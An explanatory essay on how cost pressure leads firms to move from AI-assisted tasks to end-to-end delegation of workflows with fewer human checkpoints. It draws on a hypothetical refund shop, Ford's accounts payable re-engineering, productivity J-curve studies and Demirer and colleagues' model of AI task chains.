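# How economic pressure turns AI task assistance into end-to-end delegation of workflows

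## What changes when AI moves from helping with a task to running a process

End-to-end delegation means letting an AI system run a routine process from the first request to its final effect, while people handle only the exceptions or check some of the results later. When chatbots spread through offices after 2022, employees used them mainly for single tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a document, and read the output before using it. Newer systems can also look up and change records, send messages and move money. A firm can therefore ask for a finished result instead of a draft, and it then has to decide who checks the work and when.

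A *step* is the smallest unit of work in a process, such as looking up an order. A *workflow* is the ordered series of steps that produces one finished result. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. OpenAI's developer guide, *A practical guide to building agents*, uses a stricter one, in which the language model must also control how the workflow runs. A *checkpoint* is a point in a workflow where a person must review the work before it continues.

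*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls a step done by AI *augmented* if a person verifies the output and *automated* if nobody does. A firm can therefore turn an augmented step into an automated one without changing the AI, by telling an employee to stop verifying the output.

### One refund, five arrangements

An imaginary online shop handles each refund request in six steps: receive the request, match it to an order, check the order against the returns policy, decide, pay, and confirm to the customer. A clerk working without AI needs ten minutes per request. (All the times and rates here are made up; only their rough comparison matters.) One customer bought the same kettle twice, once for $40 and once for $60, and is returning the $40 one. The AI matches the request to the $60 order.

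Suppose first that **AI drafts and a person acts**. The software finds an order and writes a suggested decision and a reply. The clerk takes six minutes to read them, open the customer's account, make the payment and send the message. She will probably notice the second kettle because she has the account open.

If instead **a person approves every action**, an agent does the work but pauses at each of the six steps until the clerk clicks to approve it. At twenty seconds a click, a case takes two minutes. In principle this is the strictest arrangement, since the clerk has six chances to catch the mistake. But in eight hours the clerk handles 240 cases and clicks 1,440 times, nearly always to approve something harmless. The clerk's attention declines as a result, which is called *approval fatigue*.

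The shop can reduce the clicking by having **a person approve only the final decision**. The agent receives, matches and checks by itself, proposes a $60 refund, and pays it once the clerk agrees. She has one minute to decide. The details she sees are consistent, with a $60 order inside the return period and a refund equal to the price. To find the error, she would have to open the purchase history and redo the match. The human time and expertise needed to tell whether an output is right is its *verification cost*, and the clerk's one minute may not be enough.

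In another arrangement, **a person sees only escalated cases**, which are those the agent hands over. OpenAI names two main triggers for *escalation*: the agent has failed too many times, or the action is risky, such as a large refund. If one case in ten escalates and takes a person five minutes, the average over all cases is thirty seconds. The kettle case doesn't escalate, because sixty dollars is not a large refund and the agent has met no obstacle. The wrong match looked right to the agent, which is why it both made the mistake and didn't ask for help.

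Last, **a person audits a sample afterwards**. Every refund goes out, and an auditor later reviews 2% of them for five minutes each, an average of six seconds per refund issued. The auditor can ask for the money back or, more usefully, discover that the agent mishandles repeat purchases and have someone fix the problem. But the auditor can only discover the problem if the sample includes an example of it. If one refund in 200 is wrong, a thousand refunds contain five wrong ones, and an audit of twenty has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

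| Arrangement | Who acts | Who can stop an error before it takes effect | Staff time per case | Staff hours per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, a person acts | Clerk | Clerk, at every step | 6 minutes | 100 |
| A person approves every action | Agent | Clerk, at every step | 2 minutes | 33 |
| A person approves only the final decision | Agent | Clerk, once | 1 minute | 17 |
| A person sees only escalated cases | Agent, except in escalated cases | Clerk, in one case out of ten | 30 seconds | 8 |
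| A person audits a sample afterwards | Agent | No person | 6 seconds | Under 2 |

End-to-end delegation covers the escalation and audit arrangements. It goes beyond what Demirer and colleagues model, in which a person always verifies at least the last step of any run of AI work.

Published scales of autonomy divide the same range a little differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is blocked or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene. Singapore's guidance for companies, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has four levels and uses payments as an example. At one level the agent needs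 approval for every payment; at the next, only for payments above a set amount; at the last, it needs none, though someone may audit its actions later. The shop may therefore be able to move from approving decisions to seeing only escalated cases by changing a single number in the settings.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in the field often use three phrases for these arrangements. A person is *in the loop* when nothing takes effect until they act or agree, as in the first three arrangements in the table. A person is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while they watch and can interrupt. The escalation arrangement comes closest to this, if staff can also see the cases that were not escalated and pull one out. When staff audit refunds afterwards, they are *out of the loop* for any individual refund.

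Human Rights Watch was already using these phrases for weapons in 2012, and it found that some weapons with a human on the loop had such limited supervision that it classed them with weapons that had no human at all. The same difficulty applies here. The US directive on such weapons also blurs the line, because its term "autonomous weapon system" includes human-supervised systems (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2013).

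On-the-loop oversight is more useful when errors take longer to do damage. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve fewer individual actions than beginners but interrupt the agent more often, and it argues that good oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters. This is reasonable for a half-hour coding session, which the user can stop partway through, but a refund that clears in two seconds is finished before anyone can intervene. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that in 2026 the most advanced businesses would begin laying the foundation for a shift to on-the-loop work. For fast and irreversible steps, that shift may amount to taking people out of the loop altogether.

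### How a checkpoint disappears

The simplest way for a firm to remove a human checkpoint is to abolish it, for example by deciding that refunds under $100 no longer need a signature. Vendors' advice can make a checkpoint temporary from the start. OpenAI tells developers to keep human oversight of cancelled orders, large refunds and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but doesn't specify how reliable the agent must be, so the oversight can end as soon as someone at the firm feels confident enough.

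A firm can also hand the checkpoint to software. In OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, a sensitive action pauses the run so that "a person or policy" can approve or reject it, and the pause works the same way for both. In the sample code, an agent's request to cancel an order stops the run, the program prints a notice that approval is required, and the next line of code grants it. That line is surely a placeholder, but a hurried firm could leave it in. Anthropic made a much more serious substitution in August 2026, when it began making an automated check of each action the default in place of approval by users, as described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

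Replacing a person in this way removes a checkpoint, as defined here, but doesn't necessarily make the process less safe. Whether it does depends on the *miss rate*, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a check lets through, and human checks have a miss rate too.

The remaining way is the hardest to see, because the checkpoint formally stays in place while the person stops checking. The clerk still has to click, her name still appears in the log beside every refund, and a manager reading the process diagram would see no change. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns that sending every agent action to a human reviewer "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and recommends pausing the agent only for high-risk decisions where human judgment changes the outcome. IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who hardly ever reject or change anything,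 and for reviewers who respond very fast.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing an AI agent's work carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but says most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Similarly, a clerk who approves 97% of an agent's refunds may not be checking them, or the agent may be right 97% of the time. To find out which, a firm has to insert cases it knows are wrong and count how many the clerk stops. Anthropic ran such a test with paid testers and found that they stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Few firms have an obvious reason to test their own staff this way, particularly if the result might oblige them to pay for slower reviewing.

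### Economic pressure and the rival explanations

The claim is that firms remove human checks because the checks cost them more than the errors would. AI reduces the cost of doing the work more than the cost of checking it, so human checking becomes the largest remaining cost and usually the longest delay. The regulator IMDA accepts part of this, describing continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale. Demirer and colleagues derive a version of the claim for AI chains, which are consecutive steps done by AI with one human check at the end.

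In the refund shop, having a clerk review only escalated cases instead of approving every decision saves half a minute per case, or 20 cents if the clerk costs $24 an hour. If the agent overpays by $20 in one refund out of 200, the errors average 10 cents per refund. Even a clerk who caught every error would then cost twice what she saved, and a retailer with a million refunds a year would free about 8,300 hours by dropping the check. This estimate leaves out fraudsters, who would soon learn which requests go through. If the agent instead underpays customers by $20, the shop loses nothing unless they complain or leave, so it has even less reason to check. The customers' loss is an *externality*, a cost of a firm's choice that falls on others and so does not enter its calculation.

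This is a tidy story, and there are at least three others that predict much the same drift.

One possible reason firms remove human checks is that agents have become better and make fewer errors, so fewer checks are needed. Anthropic has some evidence for this from its own staff: between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because someone still needs a motive to drop a check even when better agents make it possible. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is, so a very capable agent can still have to consult its user before each action.

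Another reason is that users came to trust the agents. In the same study, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone were responsible. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. That looks like trust growing with experience, though people who reach 750 sessions may have been less cautious from the start.

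The third rival explanation is that vendors changed the defaults. Many people never open the settings, so they keep whatever the vendor chose. Anthropic raises a related caveat about its own figures. At the time, Claude Code required manual approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people setting up the product the way they had always wanted it. After August 2026, several plans no longer required manual approval by default, so usage data from later months will include both users who chose to delegate and users who simply kept the default.

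These explanations imply different patterns in some cases. If better agents are the cause, checks should disappear where measured error rates have fallen and remain where they have not. If trust is the cause, the same user should check less over time even when the model stays the same. If a default setting is the cause, checks should drop suddenly on the date the default changed, mostly among people who never touched the setting. If cost is the cause, checks should disappear first where a reviewer's time is expensive and the errors fall on someone else, whether or not the agent has improved, and they should return when the errors start to cost the firm money.

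Of the rival explanations, the default setting is the hardest to separate from economic pressure, because vendors have economic reasons for choosing it. Anthropic put the safety results first when it announced the change, but it also advertised longer unattended runs and more finished work per user. A customer who accepts the default without thinking about cost may still be acting on the vendor's calculation of cost.

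## Ford's accounts payable department and the idea of redesigning the whole process

Firms were removing human checks to save money long before they had AI agents. The best-known case is Ford's accounts payable department, which did so in the 1980s with only a database and a few fixed rules. Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor with his own consulting firm, made the case famous in the *Harvard Business Review*. In *Reengineering Work* (1990), he argued that companies got little from computers because they used them to speed up old processes instead of designing new ones, and consultancies now make nearly the same argument about AI.

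### From matching documents to checking deliveries

In the early 1980s, more than 500 people worked in Ford's North American accounts payable department, which paid the company's suppliers. Management wanted to cut costs and thought new computer systems and simpler procedures would reduce the head count by about 20%. Then it looked at Mazda, where five people did the same job. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its department was five times as large as it should be, which would mean about 100 people were needed.

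The clerks' job was to match documents. The purchasing department sent them a copy of every order, material control sent a record of what had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. Fourteen items of data had to agree across the three documents before Ford could pay. The clerks spent most of their time on mismatches, holding up payment while they investigated.

Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices, though it could have helped the clerks investigate faster. Purchasing now entered each order in a database, and when goods arrived, a clerk at the receiving dock looked for a matching order. The clerk sent the goods back if there was no match. Otherwise, the clerk accepted them and recorded the delivery, and the computer then compared the order with the receipt and prepared a cheque for accounts payable to send.

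| | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | The invoice arrives | The goods arrive |
| What has to agree | 14 items across order, receipt and invoice | 3 items (part number, unit of measure, supplier code) across order and receipt |
| Who compares them | An accounts payable clerk | The computer |
| What happens if there is no match | A clerk holds the payment and investigates | The receiving clerk returns the goods |

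Ford cut the head count by 75% where it had introduced the new process, but Hammer doesn't say how much of the company that covered. Later accounts tend to leave out that the cut applied only where the new process was in place. Heaton, for example, writes in *The Reengineering Is Coming* (2026) that the department shrank from 500 people to 125.

The redesign saved so much because it prevented the mismatches that created work for the clerks. Hammer doesn't say what share of the clerks' time went on mismatches, but suppose it was 70%. Tools that cut the time needed to settle each mismatch by a third would save 23% of the department's work, close to what management first hoped for. Preventing the mismatches would save all 70%, and the computer could also take over much of the routine matching.

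People at Ford no longer compared documents before payment. A person still checked every delivery, but earlier and with the goods in view. The dock is probably a better place for a check, since refusing a wrong delivery there is easier than arguing about it weeks later. Keeping this check also meant that Ford stopped well short of end-to-end delegation.

But without invoices, Ford no longer had the supplier's own account of what it owed. Both remaining records were Ford's. Neither quantity nor price was among the three items the computer matched, so the count entered at the dock presumably determined the payment, with no outside document to check it against. Hammer writes that there were "no discrepancies between the financial record and the physical record", but the two records could agree and both be wrong. He gives no figures for mistaken payments before or after the change, and doesn't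 mention Ford restoring any of the old checks.

Some of the checking, and its cost, also moved to the suppliers. At least one of them kept printing invoices for its own accounts, threw them away, and reconciled Ford's payments against the invoices it had never sent.

Other firms copied the idea. Mobil Oil Australia largely eliminated invoices some time after installing standard business software, according to *How Mobil shed the paper-work hassle*, a case study of its purchasing and payments.

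### Why faster steps save so little

Hammer argued more generally that companies had divided work into narrow tasks and scattered them across departments, so most of the time a process took was spent between tasks. One insurer estimated that an application took 22 days to process, but that employees worked on it for only 17 minutes. Software that eliminated those 17 minutes would shorten the 22 days by about 0.05%.

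Nielsen makes the same point in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* (2026) with a process of ten equally long steps. If AI doubles a worker's speed at one of them, the whole process takes 5% less time. The saving is even smaller if the next person already has a backlog, because the work waits there instead.

Hammer's main example of the alternative was Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer. An application there went through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and usually took five to 25 days. The company made a single "case manager" responsible for each application from start to finish, supported by an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Average turnaround fell to two to five days, each case manager handled more than twice the previous volume of new applications, and the company eliminated 100 field office positions. For difficult applications, the case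 manager could consult a senior underwriter or a physician, who gave advice but did not take over the case.

Hammer somewhat conflates reducing waiting time with reducing labour. An application sitting in a tray annoys the customer but adds almost nothing to the insurer's wage bill. Ford's savings came from labour, whereas Mutual Benefit Life saved both labour and waiting time. A firm that mainly wants to cut its payroll may therefore redesign a process quite differently from one that wants to answer customers sooner.

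A checkpoint takes up the checker's time and makes the work wait, so a team trying to remove delays will soon turn to the checkpoints. Hammer told such teams to ask why a manager had to sign each purchase request, then what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, and then what would happen if the manager saw none. In the refund shop, the same steps lead from approving every decision to seeing only the large ones, and finally to seeing none before they take effect.

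One manufacturer in his article let departments order inexpensive items directly from approved vendors and charge them to a bank card. Such purchases made up some 35% of its orders, and processing one often cost more than the item itself. At the end of each month, the company compared the bank's list of transactions with its own accounts. It would discover an unjustified purchase only after the money was spent, which seems a reasonable risk for sundry items. The company kept its purchasing department for raw materials and capital equipment.

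### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a process costs money before it brings any benefit. As a result, after a firm adopts a major new technology, its measured productivity dips before rising above the old level. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose that 100 people make 100 units a week, and the firm assigns ten of them to work out a new process. Output falls to 90 units while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new process later lets the same 100 people make 120 units, productivity ends up 20% above where it began. In this example, the dip is partly an accounting effect, because the ten people were creating a better process, which is valuable but doesn't count as output.

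McElheran (2026) and co-authors found such a dip in US manufacturing, using Census Bureau data on industrial AI for 2017 and 2021. They argue that the early losses were more than an accounting effect, because firms adopting AI accumulated half-finished goods, invested in robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average, and young firms fared better than old ones. In an earlier version of the study, McElheran (2025) says that large established firms benefit from scale and have more of the supporting organisation in place, but face higher adjustment costs. The data come from factories before language-model agents existed, so the size of the dip may be quite different for office work.

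The electrification of factories is an older precedent. Heaton recounts that factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else as it was. Managers took about 40 years to work out that they could give each machine its own motor and then arrange the machines to suit the flow of production.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace AI's productivity gains to "organization capital", the durable, firm-specific knowledge that comes from doing the work. If they are right, a company that redesigns a process and dismisses the people who understood it may lose part of its investment. Demirer and colleagues explain the delay differently. They say better AI may change little until it is reliable enough for the firm to rearrange the work.

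None of these studies covers how the dip affects human oversight. But a manager who has to show savings during the dip will look for quick ones, and removing a reviewer is among the quickest because the wages stop immediately. The additional errors appear gradually, and their cost may fall on someone else's budget.

### The record of re-engineering

Re-engineering spread quickly after 1990. *Business Process Reengineering* (Balachandran, 1999) cites a 1994 survey in which 69% of US companies had a re-engineering initiative in place. The survey came from CSC Index, a consultancy that had helped develop the method and was selling it. In a survey by Louis Harris & Associates two years later, cutting costs was the main reason companies gave for their projects.

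Reengineering generally produced poor results, and Ford was clearly not a typical outcome. Art Kleiner reports in strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering* (2000) that the redesigns that worked did so very well, but that studies in the early 1990s, which he doesn't name, found 70% or more of initiatives had made things worse. Hammer and his co-author James Champy had estimated that 50% to 70% of efforts failed, yet Hammer later insisted to Personnel Today that more of the companies he had met had succeeded than failed. These figures may all be based on different definitions of failure.

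Thomas Davenport had helped found the re-engineering movement. *The New Industrial Engineering*, which he wrote with Short, presented process redesign through computers as a successor to Frederick Taylor's methods of organising labour. By 1995 he was publicly expressing regret. He told Kleiner about a consultation at Pacific Bell, a telephone company, which announced that re-engineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs when it was far from knowing how many people the new processes would need. Ford, at least by Hammer's account, had instead found a way to prevent the mismatches first, and then needed fewer people to resolve them.

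Hammer had second thoughts too. In a 1996 interview quoted in Betke's *From the Dark Side of Productivity, Part 1 of 2*, he admitted he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension".

Re-engineering had problems beyond its neglect of people. Hammer had called it an all-or-nothing proposition, and Kleiner points out that this left no time for debugging. Companies that had staked everything on a new process were under great pressure to pretend it had no errors. Strassmann (1994), in *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering*, also complained during the boom that consultants designed the new process without learning the reasons for the old one. This mistake is especially likely with human checks, because when a check works well, few errors get past it, and an outsider can easily think there were none to catch.

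Strassmann preferred gradual improvement, though his approach also removes checks. He describes a government agency that was paying $10.05 in internal charges for each employee paycheque, compared with $1.67 at a commercial firm. Its employees were drawing a diagram of everyone who handled a paycheque so that they could remove people from the sequence one at a time. He suggests they might find that the controller could approve cheques in advance and didn't need to see them. Unlike in re-engineering, someone who knows the process asks what purpose the controller served.

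### Redesign returns with AI

The consultancy McKinsey has found the same problem Hammer complained about, that workers can get faster without their firms becoming more profitable. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

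McKinsey attributes high performance with AI to workflow redesign. It classes about 6% of respondents as high performers, meaning they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them report having fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The sample had only 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned workflows. By that rough calculation, which ignores the survey's weighting, only one in six respondents who report a redesign is a high performer, though that is still far more than the 2% or so among those who report none. Firms already doing well with AI may have more resources for redesign, or enthusiasts may answer both questions too favorably. If redesign does cause the high performers'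 profits, it usually doesn't produce profits on that scale, or hasn't yet.

For *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations that were at least piloting agents, and interviewed 20 executives and specialists. The report distinguishes between "layering" agents on top of an existing process and rebuilding the process around them. Most of the leaders interviewed said their organisations were layering, and only 21% of those surveyed considered their business processes ready for agents. An AI architect at a healthcare company said it could not afford redesign for now, since only layering would show a return within three to six months. The J-curve would lead one to expect this choice from managers who cannot sustain the initial dip.

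The same leaders expect to go much further. Of these, 31% expect to have rebuilt at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% expect to have done so within four. In four years, 61% expect most of their agents to be largely autonomous, with people mainly overseeing them. Yet 70% say that an inability to trust and govern agents is holding them back now. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion, because 32% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year, but a year later 14% reported that it had.

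Layering an agent onto an existing process probably leaves more checkpoints in place than redesigning the process does, at least at first, because the existing process already has them. A firm that redesigns the process has to decide whether to keep them. It may still keep human review, and McKinsey reports that high performers are more likely than others to have determined when a person must validate the AI's output.

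Both consultancies found that their clients need more redesign, which is a service they sell. Heaton predicts that the large firms, after selling AI projects that changed little, will sell the reorganisation those projects were supposed to bring about. He also has an interest, since he works for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes gradual improvement as the alternative.

Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment by academics, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), which studied 515 startups in a three-month online programme. Every startup received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools and a three-hour technical class each week. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, the groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 255 startups in the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised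 their production around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after, while the 260 in the control group studied ordinary entrepreneurship, such as how to define a target customer.

The treated startups found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group. They also sought 39.5% less outside capital, but their demand for labour did not change. The gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a typical treated startup gained much less than the average. The amounts could also be small. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (2026) describes one success that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue, with four customers.

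Founders were randomly assigned to workshops, so this is much better evidence of cause than McKinsey's comparison. But it measures the effect of teaching founders about redesign. Nielsen says it shows that startups that redesigned their workflows earned 90% more, but the researchers did not assign any startups to redesign their workflows, and some of the additional uses of AI may have been quite ordinary. The experiment also covered only ten weeks and relied partly on what founders reported. The median startup had four people, who could reorganise their work over a weekend and had no department of 500 to reduce, which may be why the startups' gains came from growth rather than from staff cuts like Ford's.

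The researchers did not measure errors, which is the largest omission for the question of oversight. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post that thinkingaides wrote with AI assistance, notes that the researchers counted completed tasks but did not measure the quality of the output. It points to a startup that used an AI agent to plan clinical trials, apparently without an expert to validate the plans. A mistake in those plans could easily take longer than ten weeks to surface.

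FazeShift, one of the companies the treated founders studied, automates accounts receivable, the collecting side of the transaction that Ford's accounts payable department handled. In the conventional process, as Nielsen describes it, clerks carry information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank portals over eight steps. FazeShift has AI do all of this, including reconciling the records, and leaves people only the exceptions that the system flags. Ford had changed the process so that most mismatches could no longer arise. FazeShift's customers still have mismatches and now depend on the AI to detect them. If the AI matches a payment to the wrong invoice and doesn't flag it, as with the two kettles, the case never reaches a person.

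## When it is cheaper to drop the checks between steps

Demirer and colleagues use an economic model to explain why a firm that has AI handle several bookkeeping steps often won't have a clerk check the result of each one. In their model, a worker who checks only the final result of a run of AI steps spends the same time on each check, however long the run is. Every check in between is an additional expense. To avoid paying for an extra check, a firm will sometimes give AI a step that people do better.

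### The cost of a step and the cost of a chain

Three numbers describe each step. Its *manual time* is how long a worker needs to do it without AI. Its *verification time* is how long a worker needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt. Its *success probability* is the chance that an attempt is right, which is the same for every attempt. If an attempt fails, the worker has the AI try again until one succeeds.

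Call the verification time *t*, the success probability *q* and the expected time for the whole step *E*. The worker spends *t* on the first attempt, and with probability 1 − *q* she is back where she started. So *E* = *t* + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives:

*E* = *t* / *q*

If a check takes three minutes and the AI succeeds 60% of the time, the step takes five minutes on average. A firm looking at this step alone would give it to AI if a worker needed more than five minutes to do it by hand.

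In an AI chain, the worker checks only the output of the last step. One attempt at the chain therefore costs the last step's verification time, but it succeeds only if the AI gets every step right. For a chain of *n* steps, the expected time is:

*E* = *t*ₙ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each of which takes one minute to check, and the AI succeeds at each 99% of the time. Checking every step takes 10.1 minutes on average, and checking only the end takes 1.1. If the AI succeeded at each step only half the time, checking every step would take 20 minutes, but checking only the end would take more than 1,000, because nearly every run would fail at some step and have to be repeated.

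The formula leaves out the cost of running the AI. Demirer and colleagues justify this by pointing to subscriptions with no charge per use, and say that adding a charge would not change how the model works. Their assumption about retries is harder to justify. An agent that misreads a request once may well misread it again, and retries would then take more of the worker's time than the formula allows for.

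### How AI takes over a step that people do better

The paper's main example has three steps. It gives no units, but the times can be read as minutes.

| Step | Manual time | Verification time | Success probability | Expected time with AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Considered separately, steps 1 and 2 take the worker less time by hand, and only step 3 takes her less time with AI. Dividing the work that way takes her 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. But if the AI does all three steps and she checks only the final result, she spends an average of 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. She rejects most attempts and needs about four on average, but each takes only four minutes to check.

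Most of the saving comes from step 1. The AI is very good at this step, but checking its work takes 25 minutes, as long as a person would take to do the step. The firm can only avoid those 25 minutes by having the AI do step 1 and not checking the result. A person who took over at step 2 would first have to check that step 1 was right, so the AI does step 2 as well, even though it fails at it 70% of the time and a person could do it in six minutes.

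Keeping a person at step 2 therefore adds almost 20 minutes per case, even though the step itself is only six minutes of work. A manager who wants to keep that person has to justify all of the added time. Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how much better people are at a step, if the steps on either side suit AI well enough.

A firm may also remove a person from a step where the AI's error rate has not changed, because the AI has improved at the step before it. If the AI's success probability at step 1 were only 35%, the cheapest arrangement would leave steps 1 and 2 to people. At 40%, it would be cheaper to have the AI do both steps and a worker check the result of step 2, even though the AI would fail at step 2 as often as before. This makes it harder to distinguish economic pressure from the rival explanation that agents have become better.

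### Why the order of the steps matters

AI's usefulness can differ greatly between two workflows with exactly the same steps. Demirer and colleagues show this with four steps. Two of them suit AI fairly well because they take eight minutes by hand and six to verify, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. The other two are like step 2 above.

If the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest arrangement is for people to do everything without AI, which takes 28 minutes. A suitable step on its own takes 8.6 minutes with AI and eight by hand, and a chain that runs through an unsuitable step takes even longer. But if the suitable steps come one after the other, a single chain covers both in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

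To measure how scattered the suitable steps are, the paper defines a *fragmentation index*. It imagines a planner who can foresee which steps the AI would get right on the first attempt. The planner combines each unbroken run of successes into one chain, unless doing that run by hand would be cheaper, and handles every other step separately in whichever way is cheaper. The index is the planner's average cost across all possible outcomes of the attempts. When every step takes the same time to verify, the index is between 0.125 and 1.25 times the lowest cost the firm could achieve. These bounds are loose, but computing the index doesn't require finding the best arrangement.

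A step that AI does badly can thus preserve human checks on the work around it, because the person who does that step breaks up the chain. A firm that redesigns the process can remove this accidental protection. The order of the steps is fixed in the model, but a real firm could often move the manual steps to the beginning or end and leave a long run for AI in the middle.

### Why a small improvement can change the whole arrangement

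The model also shows how the delay in the productivity J-curve can arise within a single workflow. In an example with only steps 2 and 3, Demirer and colleagues measure the AI's quality with a single number, where 1 means it never fails. Step 2 is much harder than step 3, so its success probability rises more slowly at first.

The firm uses no AI if its quality is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and going from 0.90 to 0.92 saves only about six seconds per case. Just above 0.92, chaining both steps saves more time. Every further improvement also applies to the hard step, so going from 0.93 to 0.95 saves over two minutes.

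When the firm switches, the AI still succeeds at the hard step only about 42% of the time. The firm may keep a human step through several upgrades, then drop it after another of the same size. A firm that reviews its oversight only after major model releases could easily miss this, because a minor release can also trigger the change.

How soon firms reach such points depends partly on how quickly AI gets better at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year,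 according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

A firm that wants to drop its checks needs a success rate well above 50%. If failures came at a constant rate over the length of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. This conversion is rough, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and METR expects higher success rates to follow the same pattern. At that pace, the 99% horizon would grow from 23 minutes to nearly four hours within a year.

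The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Ordinary work may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks, most of which involve software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Models were also weaker at tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them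 to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A firm therefore has more reason to keep a human check on such work, but the check also usually costs more.

### How AI use is spread across real workflows

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model. The first is that the steps done by AI come in unbroken runs. The second is that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring steps. The third is that, among workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those with more scattered suitable steps use less AI.

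They used two collections of workflows. O\*NET, a US government database, lists about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. Published human ratings show which of these tasks a language model could speed up by at least half, and Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot Claude show which ones people use AI for. By these measures, AI could speed up 44% of the tasks and people were using it for 13%. O\*NET doesn't record the tasks' order, so the researchers had the language model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence.

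The other collection comes from APQC, an American organisation whose members write down business processes in the order they perform them. The collection has 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes, but no information on AI use, so the researchers looked for the most similar O\*NET task to each step and copied its labels if the match was close enough. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match, and the researchers treated the rest as untouched by AI.

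| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than after random shuffling | Average run of 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 after shuffling |
| A step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbour does | 11 percentage points more likely for each adjacent AI step; 4 to 6 points when comparing similar occupations or activities | Too little data to test |
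| Scattered steps mean less AI use | No clear effect (−0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations) | Clear negative effect (−0.26 to −0.35 standard deviations) |

The neighbour effect is the most convincing of these results. Even the smaller estimate is large given that only 13% of tasks go to AI. The effect mostly disappears for steps two places away, as one would expect if chains are short. The average run was 1.45 steps, so long chains were still rare.

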